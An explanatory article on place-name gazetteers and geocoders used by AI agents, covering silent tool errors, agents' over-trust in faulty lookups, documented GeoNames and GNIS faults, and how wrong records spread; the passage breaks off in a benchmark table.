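# When AI agents trust faulty reference tools, and how they can check them: the case of gazetteers

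## Gazetteers, geocoders and the agents that call them

A gazetteer is a database that links place names to coordinates. Web maps, route planners and disaster-response teams use gazetteers to locate named places. So do AI agents, which are language models that call outside services and use the results to decide what to do next. Gazetteers contain mistakes, as all large reference works do. A wrong entry usually reaches the agent in the same format as a correct one, and the agent may then base an answer on it.

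Take an ordinary request. Someone in El Triángulo, a neighbourhood in the Malvinas Argentinas district of greater Buenos Aires, asks an agent how far it is to the nearest clinic. The agent might work like this:

1. The model reads the question along with a list of the tools it may call, and picks a place search.
2. It writes a call containing a name, "El Triángulo, Buenos Aires, Argentina". The program that runs the model sends this call to the service.
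3. The service returns a record with a name, a type, the district and province, and a point, say 34.44° south, 58.71° west. The program adds this tool result to the text the model reads next.
4. The model calls a second search, for clinics near that point, and gets one at 34.46° south, 58.73° west.
5. The model, or a calculator it calls, works out the distance. Over short distances a flat approximation will do: d ≈ 111 km × √(Δlat² + (cos lat × Δlon)²), with the differences in degrees. Here d is about 2.9 km.
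6. The agent answers: about three kilometres.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, use symbols for the same chain: x is the task, i the tool input, o the tool output and ŷ the final answer. In our example, x is the resident's question, i is the place name, o is the record and ŷ is the three kilometres.

Companies already sell these lookups ready-made for agents. With Google's *Maps Experience agent tools*, a language model can search for places, fetch routes and turn a place name into a fixed identifier. For weather lookups, Google's *MCP Reference* requires an address to include its region or country, as in "London, UK", because different places can share a name. Wisconsin alone has at least four inhabited places called Springfield, according to *Digital gazetteers* (2025), a review of the field by Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones.

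Suppose the agent had left out the province and received a different El Triángulo, 600 km away. It would search for clinics around the wrong point, quite possibly find one a few kilometres away, and report a distance that looks normal.

### What a record holds

According to the review by Wijegunarathna and colleagues, a gazetteer record has three core parts: a place name, a feature type (river, town, post office) and a footprint, often a single pair of coordinates. Many records also include alternative names and the region the place belongs to. The three core parts are less standardized than they appear.

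Feature types differ between gazetteers because most gazetteers developed their own scheme. In the official US database, "park" could cover a forest, a monument, a lake or a cemetery until its managers removed the category in 2021. In GeoNames, a free worldwide gazetteer, "park" means a place kept for recreation, and cemeteries and lakes have their own codes.

A gazetteer also needs a convention for where to put each point, since most places are bigger than a point. According to *What is the Geographic Names Information System (GNIS)?*, the US Geological Survey (USGS) uses the approximate centre of an area, the highest point of a summit and the mouth of a stream. A river record can therefore be correct and still lie hundreds of kilometres from the stretch of river the user has in mind. Some places have two records, such as "City of Denver" for the area inside the legal boundary and "Denver"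 for the metropolitan area as people perceive it. Most communities in the database have no legal boundary, and the USGS calls their limits subjective. If two sources disagree by a few hundred metres about a neighbourhood like El Triángulo, then, neither may be wrong.

A geocoder is a service that works on top of such data. Forward geocoding turns a name or address into coordinates, and reverse geocoding turns coordinates into an address. Unlike a gazetteer, a geocoder has to match each query to a record, and the match can be wrong even when every record is right. Nominatim is the geocoder for OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers. According to Nominatim's *Search queries* page, a forward search returns a collection of the best matches. According to its *Reverse Geocoding* page, a reverse search finds the closest suitable object on the map and returns that object's address, rather than the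 exact address of the point. In a dense city, that address may belong to a different street. In one sample reply in the manual, from El Triángulo, the object is a motorway. A reverse search returns exactly one result, or an error if the map has no data for the area, so a poor match looks the same as a good one.

### Who makes them

National mapping agencies compiled most early gazetteers, each for its own country. The United Nations tried from the 1950s to assemble a world gazetteer and failed, because countries could not settle their differences. What exists now is a handful of large databases with different purposes:

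- GeoNames, which the Swiss software engineer Marc Wick founded in 2005, holds over 25 million names for more than 12 million features, 4.8 million of them populated places. It sorts them into nine feature classes and 645 finer codes. Anyone can download it, and users can correct or add entries through a wiki.
- The Geographic Names Information System (GNIS) is the official US database, with over one million features. It no longer lists hospitals: in 2021 the Survey took them out, together with schools, churches, airports and many other man-made features.
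- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *Geographic Names Server*, also known as the GEOnet Names Server or GNS, covers the world outside the United States, with over 8 million features. The agency warns that its coordinates are "approximate and intended for finding purposes".
- OpenStreetMap is a map of the world that volunteers draw and label. Agents usually reach its place names through Nominatim.
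- The Getty Thesaurus of Geographic Names serves art historians and museums, and is strong on historical and lost places. Getty's *About the TGN* page counts 3,020,110 place records and gives the same warning about coordinates as the intelligence agency.

Some of these databases share much of their data. The two US government databases have supplied the core data for modern places in the Getty thesaurus since 1987, and Getty says GeoNames consists "in large part" of the same material. Two databases may therefore agree on a detail because it came from the same source.

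The list also shows why the clinic request is harder than it sounds. GNIS would not contain the clinic, so an agent needs a richer map database or a commercial one to find it. Wijegunarathna and colleagues observe that general-purpose gazetteers offer little or no help with services of any kind. The search for the neighbourhood can also fail, because neighbourhood names are often informal and official gazetteers miss many of them. Researchers who searched an advertising website for place names in and around Cardiff found about 20 that were missing from the gazetteer of Britain's national mapping agency.

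### Why agents still look places up

Large language models know a good deal of geography, but Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026) argue in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* that an agent built on one still needs a gazetteer. Their main argument is that a language model learns from words that often appear together, while a gazetteer gives each place one identity and one location. Sydney appears in print with distant Melbourne far more often than with Canada Bay, one of its own suburbs, so how often two places are mentioned together is a poor guide to how close they are. They also compare the 25 million names in GeoNames with the fewer than 50,000 words an average adult knows. The comparison is loose, since a model's memory is nothing like an adult's vocabulary, but it does illustrate how many places hardly anyone writes about.

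Their experiment tested five text encoders, smaller models that turn a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Search systems use such models to find candidate documents quickly. Each encoder received a place name in its surrounding text and had to pick the matching entry from a gazetteer of 51,249 places. In one set-up, the encoder compared the passage with every entry at once. In the other, it followed the gazetteer's hierarchy, narrowing the search from continent to country to province to city.

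The hierarchy helped a lot with finding the right country. On a set of news articles about epidemics, one encoder's accuracy rose from 26% to 84%, and the strongest encoder's rose from 70% to 90%. The hierarchy helped much less with finding the right spot, and sometimes increased the error. On local newspaper articles, which are full of small towns with common names, the strongest encoder's average error rose from about 1,800 km to about 3,800 km. The lowest average error for any encoder on any of the four test sets was around 1,000 km. Errors this large make the results useless for finding a clinic, even allowing that a few places put on the wrong continent can raise an average a lot and that the reference gazetteer had nothing finer than city level.

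These findings don't carry over very directly to the large chat models that run agents, since Horde-Vo and colleagues tested none, and a frontier model surely recalls more places than a small encoder does. Their results also include two older models that other researchers had trained specifically to predict locations without a gazetteer. On one test set, one of these came within 161 km (100 miles, the customary threshold in this field) of the correct location in 91% of cases, but its average error was still about 200 km.

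This experiment is not the only reason to look places up. A gazetteer can change daily, as the GNS does, while a model's memory doesn't change after training. A looked-up coordinate also comes with a record that someone else can open and correct. Drawing on the literature, Wijegunarathna and colleagues similarly conclude that language models can now spot place names in text without a gazetteer, but that gazetteers are still better when a task needs precise coordinates of the right place. Horde-Vo and colleagues concede, however, that gazetteers leave out many historical, informal and foreign-language names.

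### Silent errors

Tools can fail explicitly or silently, and the difference matters to an agent. An explicit error comes with a message. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, a tool that fails can return a result with the field "isError" set to true, which the protocol's *Errors* page describes as something "the model reads and recovers from". The agent can then try again or choose another tool. A silent error is a wrong result that is well formed and carries no such message, such as the record for the wrong El Triángulo or a record for the right one with a wrong longitude.

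In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately broke the tools that six models were using. Some failures produced a visible error, while others altered a returned value but kept its type and shape. The models noticed the visible errors far more often. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the channel that carries error messages rather than to the content of what a tool returns.

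The two El Triángulo mistakes have different causes. According to Sun and colleagues, a tool's output is right only if the input was right, the surrounding information was correct and sufficient, and the tool itself worked properly. An agent that leaves out the province has sent a poor input, and it can fix that by asking again with more detail. If the database has the wrong longitude, rewording the query does not help, and the agent needs another source or some way to tell that the record is wrong.

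Not every error needs to be corrected. Sun and colleagues call a mistake critical only when the distance between the tool's output o and the true output o* exceeds a threshold ε that depends on the task, written d(o, o*) > ε. For place data, d can be physical distance. If the resident of El Triángulo wants to know whether to walk or take a bus, an error of three kilometres would change the answer but one of 200 metres would not. If the question is which country El Triángulo is in, even an error of 100 km might do no harm, unless a border is nearby.

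### Trust and over-trust

An agent over-trusts a tool when it accepts a result that the evidence available to it should have made it doubt or check. That evidence can come from the model's own knowledge, the user's question or the record itself, for example if the record for a neighbourhood of Buenos Aires describes a river or gives a point in Spain. Not every accepted error is over-trust. Tools exist to supply what the model does not know, so accepting their results is usually right. An agent that has never come across El Triángulo and receives a plausible record in the right district has no reason to object, even if the point is 2 km off.

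In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) use two measures to distinguish overreliance from merely adopting corrupted content. The adoption rate is the share of cases with a corrupted tool result in which the agent's final answer repeats the corrupted content. They point out that this alone does not establish overreliance, because the agent may have had no other information to use. So they also compute an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the tool.

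The override rate is a better measure, but it is not the same as over-trust. Yang and colleagues count a question as one the model can answer if it succeeds in at least two of three attempts without the tool. If a model is right from memory two times in three, a gazetteer is right 99 times in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, then the gazetteer is right in about 98% of the disagreements where one of them is right. Deferring to it is good policy, even though this will occasionally replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The override rate also misses some over-trust, such as when a model that knows nothing about a village accepts a record that contradicts itself. Over-trust is clearer in one of Yang and colleagues' tests, where a search result gave the chancellor of Germany as "11" and agents adopted unrelated answers of this kind in more than one run in ten.

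### Why places make a good test

Errors in coordinates can be measured as distances, so an experimenter can vary the error, from 300 metres to 300 km for example, and see how large it must be before an agent objects. An error such as the wrong chancellor's name in a corrupted search result has no comparable scale. Many place errors can also be checked against other information. A point should fall inside the region named in its record, a village should not be in the sea, and other databases usually have an entry for the same place. A calculator's errors are measurable too, but a model can often redo the sum itself, so they don't test the same thing as errors in a tool the model has to rely on.

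Most experiments on over-trust, however, used other tools. Sun and colleagues tested a broken calculator and an object detector that misidentified things for a household robot. Yang and colleagues corrupted web search, a code executor and summaries from a second language model. Kraishan's tasks ran in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading interface and travel booking, and none of the earlier fault-injection studies that Kraishan lists centred on a gazetteer. Applying these results to place lookups requires an inference, and errors there could be harder or easier to catch. Models probably know the coordinates of small places less well than they know arithmetic, so they are less able to recognise a wrong record. But a gazetteer record includes a type and a parent region as well as a point, which gives an agent more to check than a single number from a calculator.

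## Documented faults in gazetteers

*Assessment of the Accuracy of GeoNames Gazetteer Data* (Ahlers, 2013) was, to Ahlers's knowledge, the first study of data quality in GeoNames. He had been building a search engine for Honduras and wanted to use GeoNames as its reference for place locations. When he tried to match GeoNames records to Wikipedia articles, he found places with the same or nearly the same name close together. He then plotted every record for the country and found that many points lay on a regular grid and some lay in the sea or in neighbouring countries.

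He counted three of the faults in nine countries. The 2013 counts cover populated places, the feature class for anything from a capital city to a hamlet:

| Country | Populated places | On whole minutes | Sharing a point | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 12,237 | 77% | 39% | 1.9% |
| El Salvador | 3,844 | 72% | 11% | 1.4% |
| Guatemala | 6,497 | 86% | 21% | 0.7% |
| Belize | 434 | 79% | 5% | 0.5% |
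| Nicaragua | 2,938 | 19% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Costa Rica | 2,427 | 22% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Panama | 6,819 | 87% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Norway | 9,863 | 56% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Germany | 91,308 | 21% | 1% | 0.2% |

A place shares a point if a differently named place of the same type has exactly the same coordinates. A place is a near-duplicate if another record with the same name and type lies within 2 km of it.

### Coordinates cut to whole minutes

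In 2013 GeoNames placed Florencia, a neighbourhood of the Honduran capital Tegucigalpa, at 14.08333, −87.18333. Most likely someone recorded the position only to the nearest minute (a sixtieth of a degree), and it was later converted to decimals. In degrees, minutes and seconds it is exactly 14°05′00″ N, 87°11′00″ W, since 0.08333 × 60 = 5.00 and 0.18333 × 60 = 11.00. The conversion hid the rounding by giving five decimal places, which suggest precision to about a metre.

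One such record could be a coincidence. If coordinates are given to the whole second, the latitude and longitude each have a 1 in 60 chance of ending in zero seconds, so both do in one record out of 3,600. (Ahlers gives one in 10,000, which would be right if a minute had 100 seconds.) Chance would produce three or four such records among the 12,237 populated places in Honduras, but Ahlers counted 9,391.

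The problem also occurs in richer countries. Ahlers (2015), in *Surveying GeoNames Gazetteer Data for the Nordic Countries*, found whole-minute coordinates for 76% of populated places in Sweden, 74% in both Finland and Iceland, and 56% in Norway. Denmark had the lowest share at 6%, which is still about 200 times what chance would give.

Ahlers could not trace the cause, though he suspected low-resolution paper maps. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) gives a likely answer in the help pages of its database, one of the main sources of GeoNames. From 1947 until 1993, its compilers recorded places to the nearest minute because that was the standard for printed gazetteers. A test that Ahlers made with satellite images also fits this explanation. The errors in his sample pointed in all directions, as they would after rounding. Dropping the seconds without rounding would have shifted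 every point in Honduras in the same direction.

The explanation works less well for Germany, where the whole-minute places cluster in a few regions, including the states of Schleswig-Holstein, Rhineland-Palatinate and Thuringia. Ahlers attributed this to data from the individual states. In Honduras, the finer coordinates fill a large rectangle in the south and a smaller one in the northwest, and the rectangles extend across national borders. Someone may have worked through particular map sheets at a higher resolution, but this is a guess.

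A minute of latitude or longitude is about 1.8 km in Honduras, so rounding to the nearest minute can by itself move a point by up to about 1.3 km. This hardly matters for a large city, since the point will usually still fall inside it. But neighbourhoods are often less than a kilometre across, so the point may well fall in a different one. If the nearest clinic is 500 metres from the middle of Florencia, an agent that measures from the recorded point could report any distance from zero to 1.8 km.

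The clinic's position may have the same fault. *A spatial database of health facilities managed by the public health sector* (2019) covers sub-Saharan Africa. Researchers had no coordinates for about 40,000 of some 99,000 facilities, and they filled in 6,270 of these from GeoNames by matching each facility's name to a place name.

GeoNames has not fully fixed the fault. In a 2024 copy of its list of the largest Honduran cities, three of the top ten (El Progreso, La Lima and Danlí) still had coordinates on whole minutes, as far as the page's three decimals can show. *Overall summary* provides automatic statistics for a GeoNames download from 2024 or later, in which 87 records share the latitude −33.18333, exactly 33°11′00″ S. The six other latitudes in the same small sample have between one and four records each. At least some Honduran points are now more precise at the source, where the current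 NGA record for the village of Yarumela gives 14.335781, −87.645575.

None of this gives a new percentage to compare with the 77%, and there appears to be no published recount. A recount would not be hard, because GeoNames offers a file for each country, and a short script can multiply the coordinates by 60 and count the records where both results are whole numbers.

### Two places at one point, one place at two

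Rounding also gives neighbouring places the same coordinates. In 2013, 4,823 populated places in Honduras had exactly the same coordinates as at least one place with a different name. On the GeoNames map of Tegucigalpa, one marker hid three others. The fault is rarer where coordinates are more precise, as in Germany. In the Nordic countries, Ahlers found it in no more than 9% of places.

An agent that asks for the distance between two neighbourhoods recorded at the same grid point will get zero. It can also get the wrong neighbours for them, because places on the grid can only be certain distances apart. Around Tegucigalpa, the shortest possible distances are 0, 1.8, 2.6 and 3.6 km. In reverse geocoding, if four neighbourhoods share the nearest point, the service has no geographical reason to choose one name over the others, and the agent sees only the name it returns.

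Near-duplicates are the opposite case, in which one place probably has two or more records. Ahlers found 232 such records in Honduras. Most came in pairs, but one group had six. His example is El Remolino, which GeoNames listed twice, 240 metres apart, although the satellite image showed only one very small settlement. Ahlers identified near-duplicates only by name, type and distance, so some of the 232 could be separate hamlets that share a name.

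Duplicates cause little error in distances, because by this definition the two points are never more than 2 km apart, but they affect counts more. An agent that adds up the villages in a flood zone will count El Remolino twice. An agent that finds both entries may also ask the user to choose between them, even though they are the same place.

### Points in the sea or in another country

When Ahlers plotted the GeoNames records for Honduras over a map of national borders, a block of them lay inside El Salvador. He attributed some of these to the 1969 war between the two countries, which left pockets of disputed land along the border. GeoNames did not yet reflect the settlement they reached in the 1990s. He found no explanation for a second block further northeast, or for a scattering of points much further away.

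On the Caribbean coast of Honduras, the gazetteer placed a string of places in the sea, in a line that followed the shore. From a few towns whose positions he knew, Ahlers estimated that the points were about 5.5 km too far to the west-northwest. The towns are only about a kilometre wide, so the error is several times their size. It may have come from data in a different coordinate system. But some other towns on the same coast were in the right place, as were the islands in the south, so no single correction would fix the whole country.

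Moving only the points in the sea back onto land would be risky, because the same shift may affect points further inland, where it doesn't show. The moved points might land on top of inland places that are still displaced, and the distances between the two groups would become less accurate. An agent has the same problem. It could notice a village in the sea, but a village 5.5 km from its true position would look fine if it were on land and in the right province.

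Ahlers did not count how many places these errors affected. They also occur outside Honduras. In 2015 he found populated places in the Faroe Islands plotted as much as 25 km offshore. Volunteers who imported NGA data into OpenStreetMap found similar errors. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *GEOnet Names Server* page, places are often two to three kilometres from their true location, and a "small but significant" number of entries are wrong, including some in the wrong country. The page reports the mappers' experience rather than a measurement, but rounding to the minute cannot explain errors of two to three kilometres.

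### Neighbourhoods and railway sidings filed as towns

Florencia's record had a second fault. GeoNames has a code for a section of a populated place, such as a city district, but it listed Florencia as an ordinary populated place. It also put Florencia directly under the department of Francisco Morazán, with no link to Tegucigalpa, so Florencia appeared to be a separate town. In 2013, only three places in Honduras had the section code, compared with 245 in Norway and 2,561 in Germany.

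The source data may again be the cause. The OpenStreetMap mappers complain that the NGA database generally uses one code for all inhabited places, from cities to "what is now just a farm house". Some entries have since been corrected, but mostly outside Honduras. A September 2025 copy of GeoNames' *Feature Statistic Honduras* lists 19 city sections and 12,047 ordinary populated places. A November 2025 copy for Norway lists 616 city sections.

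This kind of error can lead to a bad answer even when the coordinates are accurate. A search for "Florencia, Tegucigalpa" may fail because nothing in the record connects the two, and the agent may then choose a Florencia somewhere else. A reverse search from a street in the capital may return Florencia as the nearest town and leave out the city it belongs to. Population figures would help tell a city from a neighbourhood, but in 2013 GeoNames had them for only 3 to 7% of populated places in the Latin American countries that Ahlers studied.

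In the United States the same class covers things that were never settlements at all. Wikipedia's *Reliability of GNIS data*, an essay by some of the encyclopedia's volunteer editors, collects cases in which the official US database lists railway sidings, ranches and windmills as populated places. They belong in a class called "locale". Among the examples:

- Susie, Washington, turned out to be one of a group of industrial rail spurs on the Hanford nuclear site, apparently named after railway employees.
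- Monkey Box, Florida, was a literal box in the marshes of Lake Okeechobee.
- Fish Pond, Kentucky, was a pond.
- Haberman, New York, was a station built for a factory in Queens.

Most entries in the database come from the Geological Survey's topographic maps, where the labels for communities and railway stations differ only slightly in typeface or letter spacing. The errors arose because people who transcribed the maps by hand missed the difference. Haberman later appeared on Google Maps as a neighbourhood.

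The essay has no figure for how often this happened. Its examples come from debates about deleting particular Wikipedia articles, and they can't be used to estimate a rate because editors start with names that look suspicious. For many individual cases, the editors have good evidence from old maps, local histories and the printed *National Gazetteer*, which often puts the same entry in a different class.

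These faults don't officially breach any standard. The US Board on Geographic Names decides what places are called, but under its 2016 rules, quoted in the essay, feature classes exist for search and retrieval and "have no status as standards". An agent can therefore treat the spelling of a GNIS name as authoritative, but not the feature class. If a driver low on fuel asks for the nearest town, the agent should look further into a record marked "populated place" before sending the driver 40 km down a desert road.

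Wikipedia editors generally regard GNIS coordinates as accurate, apart from occasional typing errors. They have set up clean-up projects for several states, including California, Kentucky and Washington, but these correct Wikipedia, not GNIS.

The US Geological Survey stopped maintaining GNIS records for hospitals, schools and churches in October 2014 but did not remove them until 2021, when they were almost seven years out of date. An agent that uses an older copy of the database may still send someone to a hospital that has closed.

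### Errors made in conversion

The largest errors tend to arise when people convert data from one format to another. DBpedia, for example, converts Wikipedia articles into linked data, which stores each fact, such as the latitude of Stockholm, as a separate machine-readable statement. In *Moon Landing or Safari?* (2016), Janowicz, Hu and colleagues mapped about 15 million places from DBpedia, GeoNames and other linked-data collections, and concluded that about 10% of the spatial data was wrong to some degree. They do not show how they arrived at this figure, and it may include mild faults such as coarse coordinates, so it is not a reliable estimate of the chance that any one record is badly wrong.

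Their examples are more useful than the total because they looked for patterns and often found a cause. Many American places also appeared in China. The Spanish Wikipedia marks western longitudes with an O, for *oeste*, and the conversion program probably dropped the letter instead of changing it to a W or a minus sign, which moved a place at 119.8° west to 119.8° east. A second New Zealand appeared in the northern hemisphere. A large X across the middle of the map came from records in which latitude and longitude had the same value, apparently because a program had mixed up the two.

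DBpedia also had coordinates for the Apollo 11 landing site on the Moon, but the format it used assumes that all coordinates are on Earth. Janowicz and colleagues report that this put the landing in southern Algeria, but the coordinates they print, latitude 0.69 and longitude 23.43, are in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Swapping the two numbers, an error the paper warns about, gives a location in southern Algeria.

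Many mapping services return the point 0, 0, in the Gulf of Guinea, when they cannot find an address. They should return an explicit error, because an agent that doesn't know this convention will mistake the failed search for a real location. GeoNames had also put a record for the Earth at that point, with a population of 6,814,400,000, so adding up the population of all places within 500 miles of it would have given more than the population of the world.

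Janowicz and colleagues also tested statements about direction, such as the claim that Oxnard, California, lies south of Ventura. They compared 100,000 of these statements from DBpedia with DBpedia's own coordinates, and 26% did not match. Some of the mismatch comes from reducing a city to a point, so a statement can fail the test even if a local would not call it wrong. When they covered both cities with a grid of points one kilometre apart and compared every pair, Oxnard was to the south in 35% of cases and to the southeast in 50%.

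The team reported the errors to the data providers, who had fixed some of them by the time the paper appeared. The remaining errors are probably the easiest for an agent to catch. A Californian town whose coordinates fall in China is about 10,000 km off, and the record usually also names the county or state.

### Missing places

A gazetteer can also mislead by what it leaves out. GeoNames lists almost the same number of ordinary populated places for Norway as for Honduras, about 12,000 each. For other features the two countries have little in common, as the 2025 copies of its statistics show:

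| Feature | Norway | Honduras |
|---|---|---|
| Farms | 123,007 | 58 |
| Hills | 133,890 | 281 |
| Ponds | 50,859 | 1 |
| Churches | 1,686 | 1 |
| Hospitals | 12 | 13 |

Honduras surely has more than the one church listed in GeoNames. The most likely reason for the gap with Norway is that GeoNames imported a detailed national list for Norway and had nothing similar for Honduras. Ahlers suspected this in 2015, when he noticed that Norway had three times as many points of interest as populated places and Iceland had 13 times as many, while the other larger Nordic countries had fewer points of interest than populated places. The hospital counts are far too low for both Norway and Honduras.

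*A quantitative analysis of global gazetteers* (Acheson, De Sabbata and Purves, 2017) mapped populated places, streams, mountains and hills in GeoNames and the Getty thesaurus. Around the world, the density of a feature type often changed sharply at national borders, and a few countries dominated the data for natural features. Streams and hills don't stop at borders, so these jumps must come from how the data was collected. The two gazetteers also differed widely. For Norway, Ahlers counted 679 places in Getty in 2015, against 9,886 populated places in GeoNames.

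Wealth and population explain part of the pattern. *Mapping Information Wealth and Poverty* (Graham and De Sabbata, Oxford Internet Institute, 2016) also links the density of GeoNames entries in a country to its policies on internet access and open data. *Mapping the GeoNames Gazetteer*, the institute's earlier analysis of the same data, found little sign that opening a platform to the public makes its coverage more even.

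If a place is missing from a gazetteer, the best outcome is an empty result, which an agent can report. A worse outcome is a match with a different place of the same name, as in the El Triángulo example. Searches for the nearest feature have a similar weakness. For any point in Honduras, the nearest church in GeoNames is the same one.

### Open editing and invented places

Open editing makes GeoNames easier to correct but can also make it less consistent. Volunteers know their own area and can correct a record within minutes, and Ahlers thought some of the scattered precise points in Honduras were user corrections. But volunteers also follow different conventions. *Spatializing 6,000 years of global urbanization from 3700 BC to AD 2000* (2016) reports that most GeoNames cities have a point at the centre of their area but some have it elsewhere in the city, probably because of user edits.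 Wijegunarathna and colleagues describe proposals to rate contributors of volunteered data by experience, local knowledge and reputation, but such ratings would help an agent only if they came with the record.

Mapmakers have deliberately added invented towns to their maps, usually to catch competitors who copy them but sometimes as a joke. The official Michigan road map of 1978–79 showed two false towns in Ohio, Beatosu and Goblu, whose names were a joke for University of Michigan fans. Google Maps once showed a town called Argleton in empty fields in Lancashire, which was either a trap or a mistake and was later removed. Nobody knows how many invented towns remain in gazetteers, but rounded coordinates and wrong feature types affect so many records that invented towns are unlikely to be a major source of wrong answers.

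### No record of the source

GeoNames merges data from many sources but does not publish how, and in 2013 it did not show the source of each record. Without that information, Ahlers could see that Honduras had a coarse source and a fine one, but he could not name either or separate the shifted towns on the coast from the correct ones. Getty does list the contributing sources for its records.

The main table of the GeoNames download from 2024 or later has 17 fields, including name, coordinates, type, population, time zone and date of last change, but there is still no field for the source or accuracy of the coordinates. An agent that receives Florencia's record therefore can't look up whether the point came from a satellite image, a local resident or a printed gazetteer of the 1950s.

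The date of last change sometimes gives a hint. In that download, 171 records carry the date 1 November 1993. GeoNames did not exist until 2005, so the date must have come with imported data. The compilers of the NGA database began to move away from coordinates in whole minutes in 1993.

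## How a wrong record is copied from source to source and into an agent's answer

Most people who rely on a gazetteer see its records only in a map label, a weather page or an agent's reply. By then a record may have passed through several other databases, and anyone who copied it could have added a mistake or dropped a warning that came with it.

### A railway siding with hotels

Jolly Dump, in western South Dakota, was a spot where workers loaded and unloaded railway wagons. According to Wikipedia's essay on GNIS, it was never anything more, but GNIS listed it as a populated place. A web search for the name brought up a weather forecast, a list of nearby FedEx offices, a Facebook page called "Things to do in Jolly Dump" and a travel site promising a "fantastic range of hotels", some with five stars.

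Sites like these take a list of place names and coordinates, generate a page for each, and fill it with listings for whatever is nearby, so probably nobody at these companies decided that Jolly Dump was a town. The hotels may well be real ones in Spearfish, a town of 11,900 people seven miles to the south. The copies leave out the caveat that GNIS feature classes have no official standing.

Wikipedia volunteers made some of these errors worse. They created thousands of short articles from GNIS and often changed "populated place" to "unincorporated community". Google Maps then copied that phrase into its descriptions of the places. The essay gives the example of Jones Windmill, "an unincorporated community in Smith County". The phrase sounds like an official status that the county could confirm, but it was based only on an editor's reading of the GNIS class. The editor could have noticed the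 problem by looking for a second source that used the phrase.

The Haberman error passed through fewer sources. Wikipedia already had an article about the railway station in Queens, based on another source, so its editors did not repeat the mistake. The false neighbourhood still appeared on Google Maps until 2019, 21 years after the station closed. The online gazetteer RoadsideThoughts lists Haberman as a community even though its compilers looked for the name in an atlas of the 1890s and did not find it. The missing name is weak evidence against a community, since the station opened only in 1892, but it was a reason to look further.

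RoadsideThoughts also has a page for Jolly Dump, last updated in April 2025. It gives the coordinates as 44.593595, −103.867982, a precision of about ten centimetres. Unlike most copies, it names GNIS as the source of the coordinates and advises readers to double-check the location. But the mistake is in the feature class, which the warning does not cover, and the location may be correct.

A fairly simple check can catch some of these errors. In *Identifying Wisconsin's Cartographic Phantoms*, Hasinoff and Veregin (2023) compared GNIS communities with Wisconsin's map of property parcels. They drew a circle with a quarter-mile radius around each community's point and counted the residential parcels inside, excluding those with only a shed or garage. Fifty-eight circles contained none. After looking at aerial images and visiting some of the sites, they judged 31 of the 58 to be likely phantoms,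 communities that exist only on maps. The check finds only the clearest cases. When they later tried a stricter definition of a hamlet, with at least four homes and five buildings in use, 52% of the phantoms they had already verified met it.

Hasinoff and Veregin asked the US Geological Survey to reclassify the 31 places as historical, and the Survey began updating the records. But a correction at the source may not reach the copies. Wisconsin Geospatial News' *There's No There There! (Part 1)* gives the example of Bakers Corners, a road junction among farms. Its name had gone out of use by 1947, yet the Survey printed it on its 2010 and 2013 maps of the area. The Survey dropped the name from later editions, but Google Maps kept showing it.

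### The garden in Pretoria

A record with little wrong with it at the start can also do harm once other sources copy it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency needed one point to represent Pretoria, the administrative capital of South Africa. Its geographers used medium-scale maps and aimed for the centre of the populated area. Gizmodo's *How Cartographers for the U.S. Military Inadvertently Created a House of Horrors* reports that the point fell in a suburb north of the city centre, in the back garden of a house where a nurse lived with her son, a lawyer.

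MaxMind, an American company that estimates the location of internet devices from their IP addresses, used the agency's data. It had worked out that organisations in Pretoria operated more than a million addresses, and it gave all those addresses the agency's point for the city. MaxMind did qualify each entry in its database with an "accuracy radius", which shows how large an area the point stands for and can range from a few miles to thousands.

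Two other IP databases used MaxMind as a source. A popular lookup site, IPlocation.net, took its data from those two and ignored the radius, so someone who typed in an IP address from Pretoria saw a pin on a particular house.

Strangers began coming to the house in 2013, up to seven times in some months. A private investigator searching for an abducted girl insisted that his tracking device "could not be wrong". Police commandos looking for two iPads stormed the property, and one pointed a gun through the door at the mother while she was eating dinner. Officers seized a laptop at a neighbour's house and took the tenant in for questioning. The owners of a leather-goods shop accused the son of harassing them online and threatened to sue him.

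Several people could have noticed. MaxMind was in the best position, because in 2016 the same reporter, Kashmir Hill, had told the company that it was assigning 90 million addresses to a farm in Kansas, its default point for the United States. MaxMind then moved more than a hundred of its most common points to lakes, forests and parks. The garden in Pretoria was the 104th most common and seems to have narrowly missed being moved. The intelligence agency heard nothing from the people its point affected until the family complained. Their complaint was the first such request from a private citizen in at least seven years. The police and investigators who came to the house could have asked why so many unrelated crimes led there, but according to Gizmodo none did.

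Martin Olivier, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, worked out the cause within three days. One of his clues was a website that gave Muslim prayer times for Pretoria and used the same coordinates for the whole city. The coordinates were useless for finding a stolen phone but accurate enough for prayer times, which follow the sun. In Pretoria, a point ten kilometres too far east or west changes them by about 24 seconds.

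The agency eventually moved its point to Church Square, in the historic centre, and MaxMind moved its own to a lake in an industrial part of the city. Without the radius, an agent that compared the two might conclude that one was wrong, although both mean only "somewhere in Pretoria". A developer can easily lose the radius again by writing a tool that passes only latitude and longitude to the model.

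### A geocoder and the swamps of Virginia

An agent can also drop a qualification while working on a single question. Mioduski (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants*, asked OpenAI models to locate land that settlers received between 1695 and 1732. The written descriptions mention creeks, swamps and neighbours' property lines, and many of the names have since changed or vanished. A reconstructed map of the old boundaries gave the true positions of 43 grants.

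Two models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, each did the task in two ways. In one, they gave coordinates from memory. In the other, they could search Google's geocoder, restricted to Virginia, and use a second tool to average two or more points.

| Model | Mean error (95% interval) | Median error | Within 5 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, memory | 28.5 km (22.7–35.1) | 25.4 km | 2 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
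| GPT-4.1, geocoder | 37.2 km (30.1–45.0) | 34.2 km | 6 of 43 | 14 of 43 |
| o4-mini, memory | 41.6 km (33.8–50.1) | 27.4 km | 0 of 43 | 16 of 43 |
| o4-mini, geocoder | 37.6 km (30.9–45.0) | 33.6 km | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |

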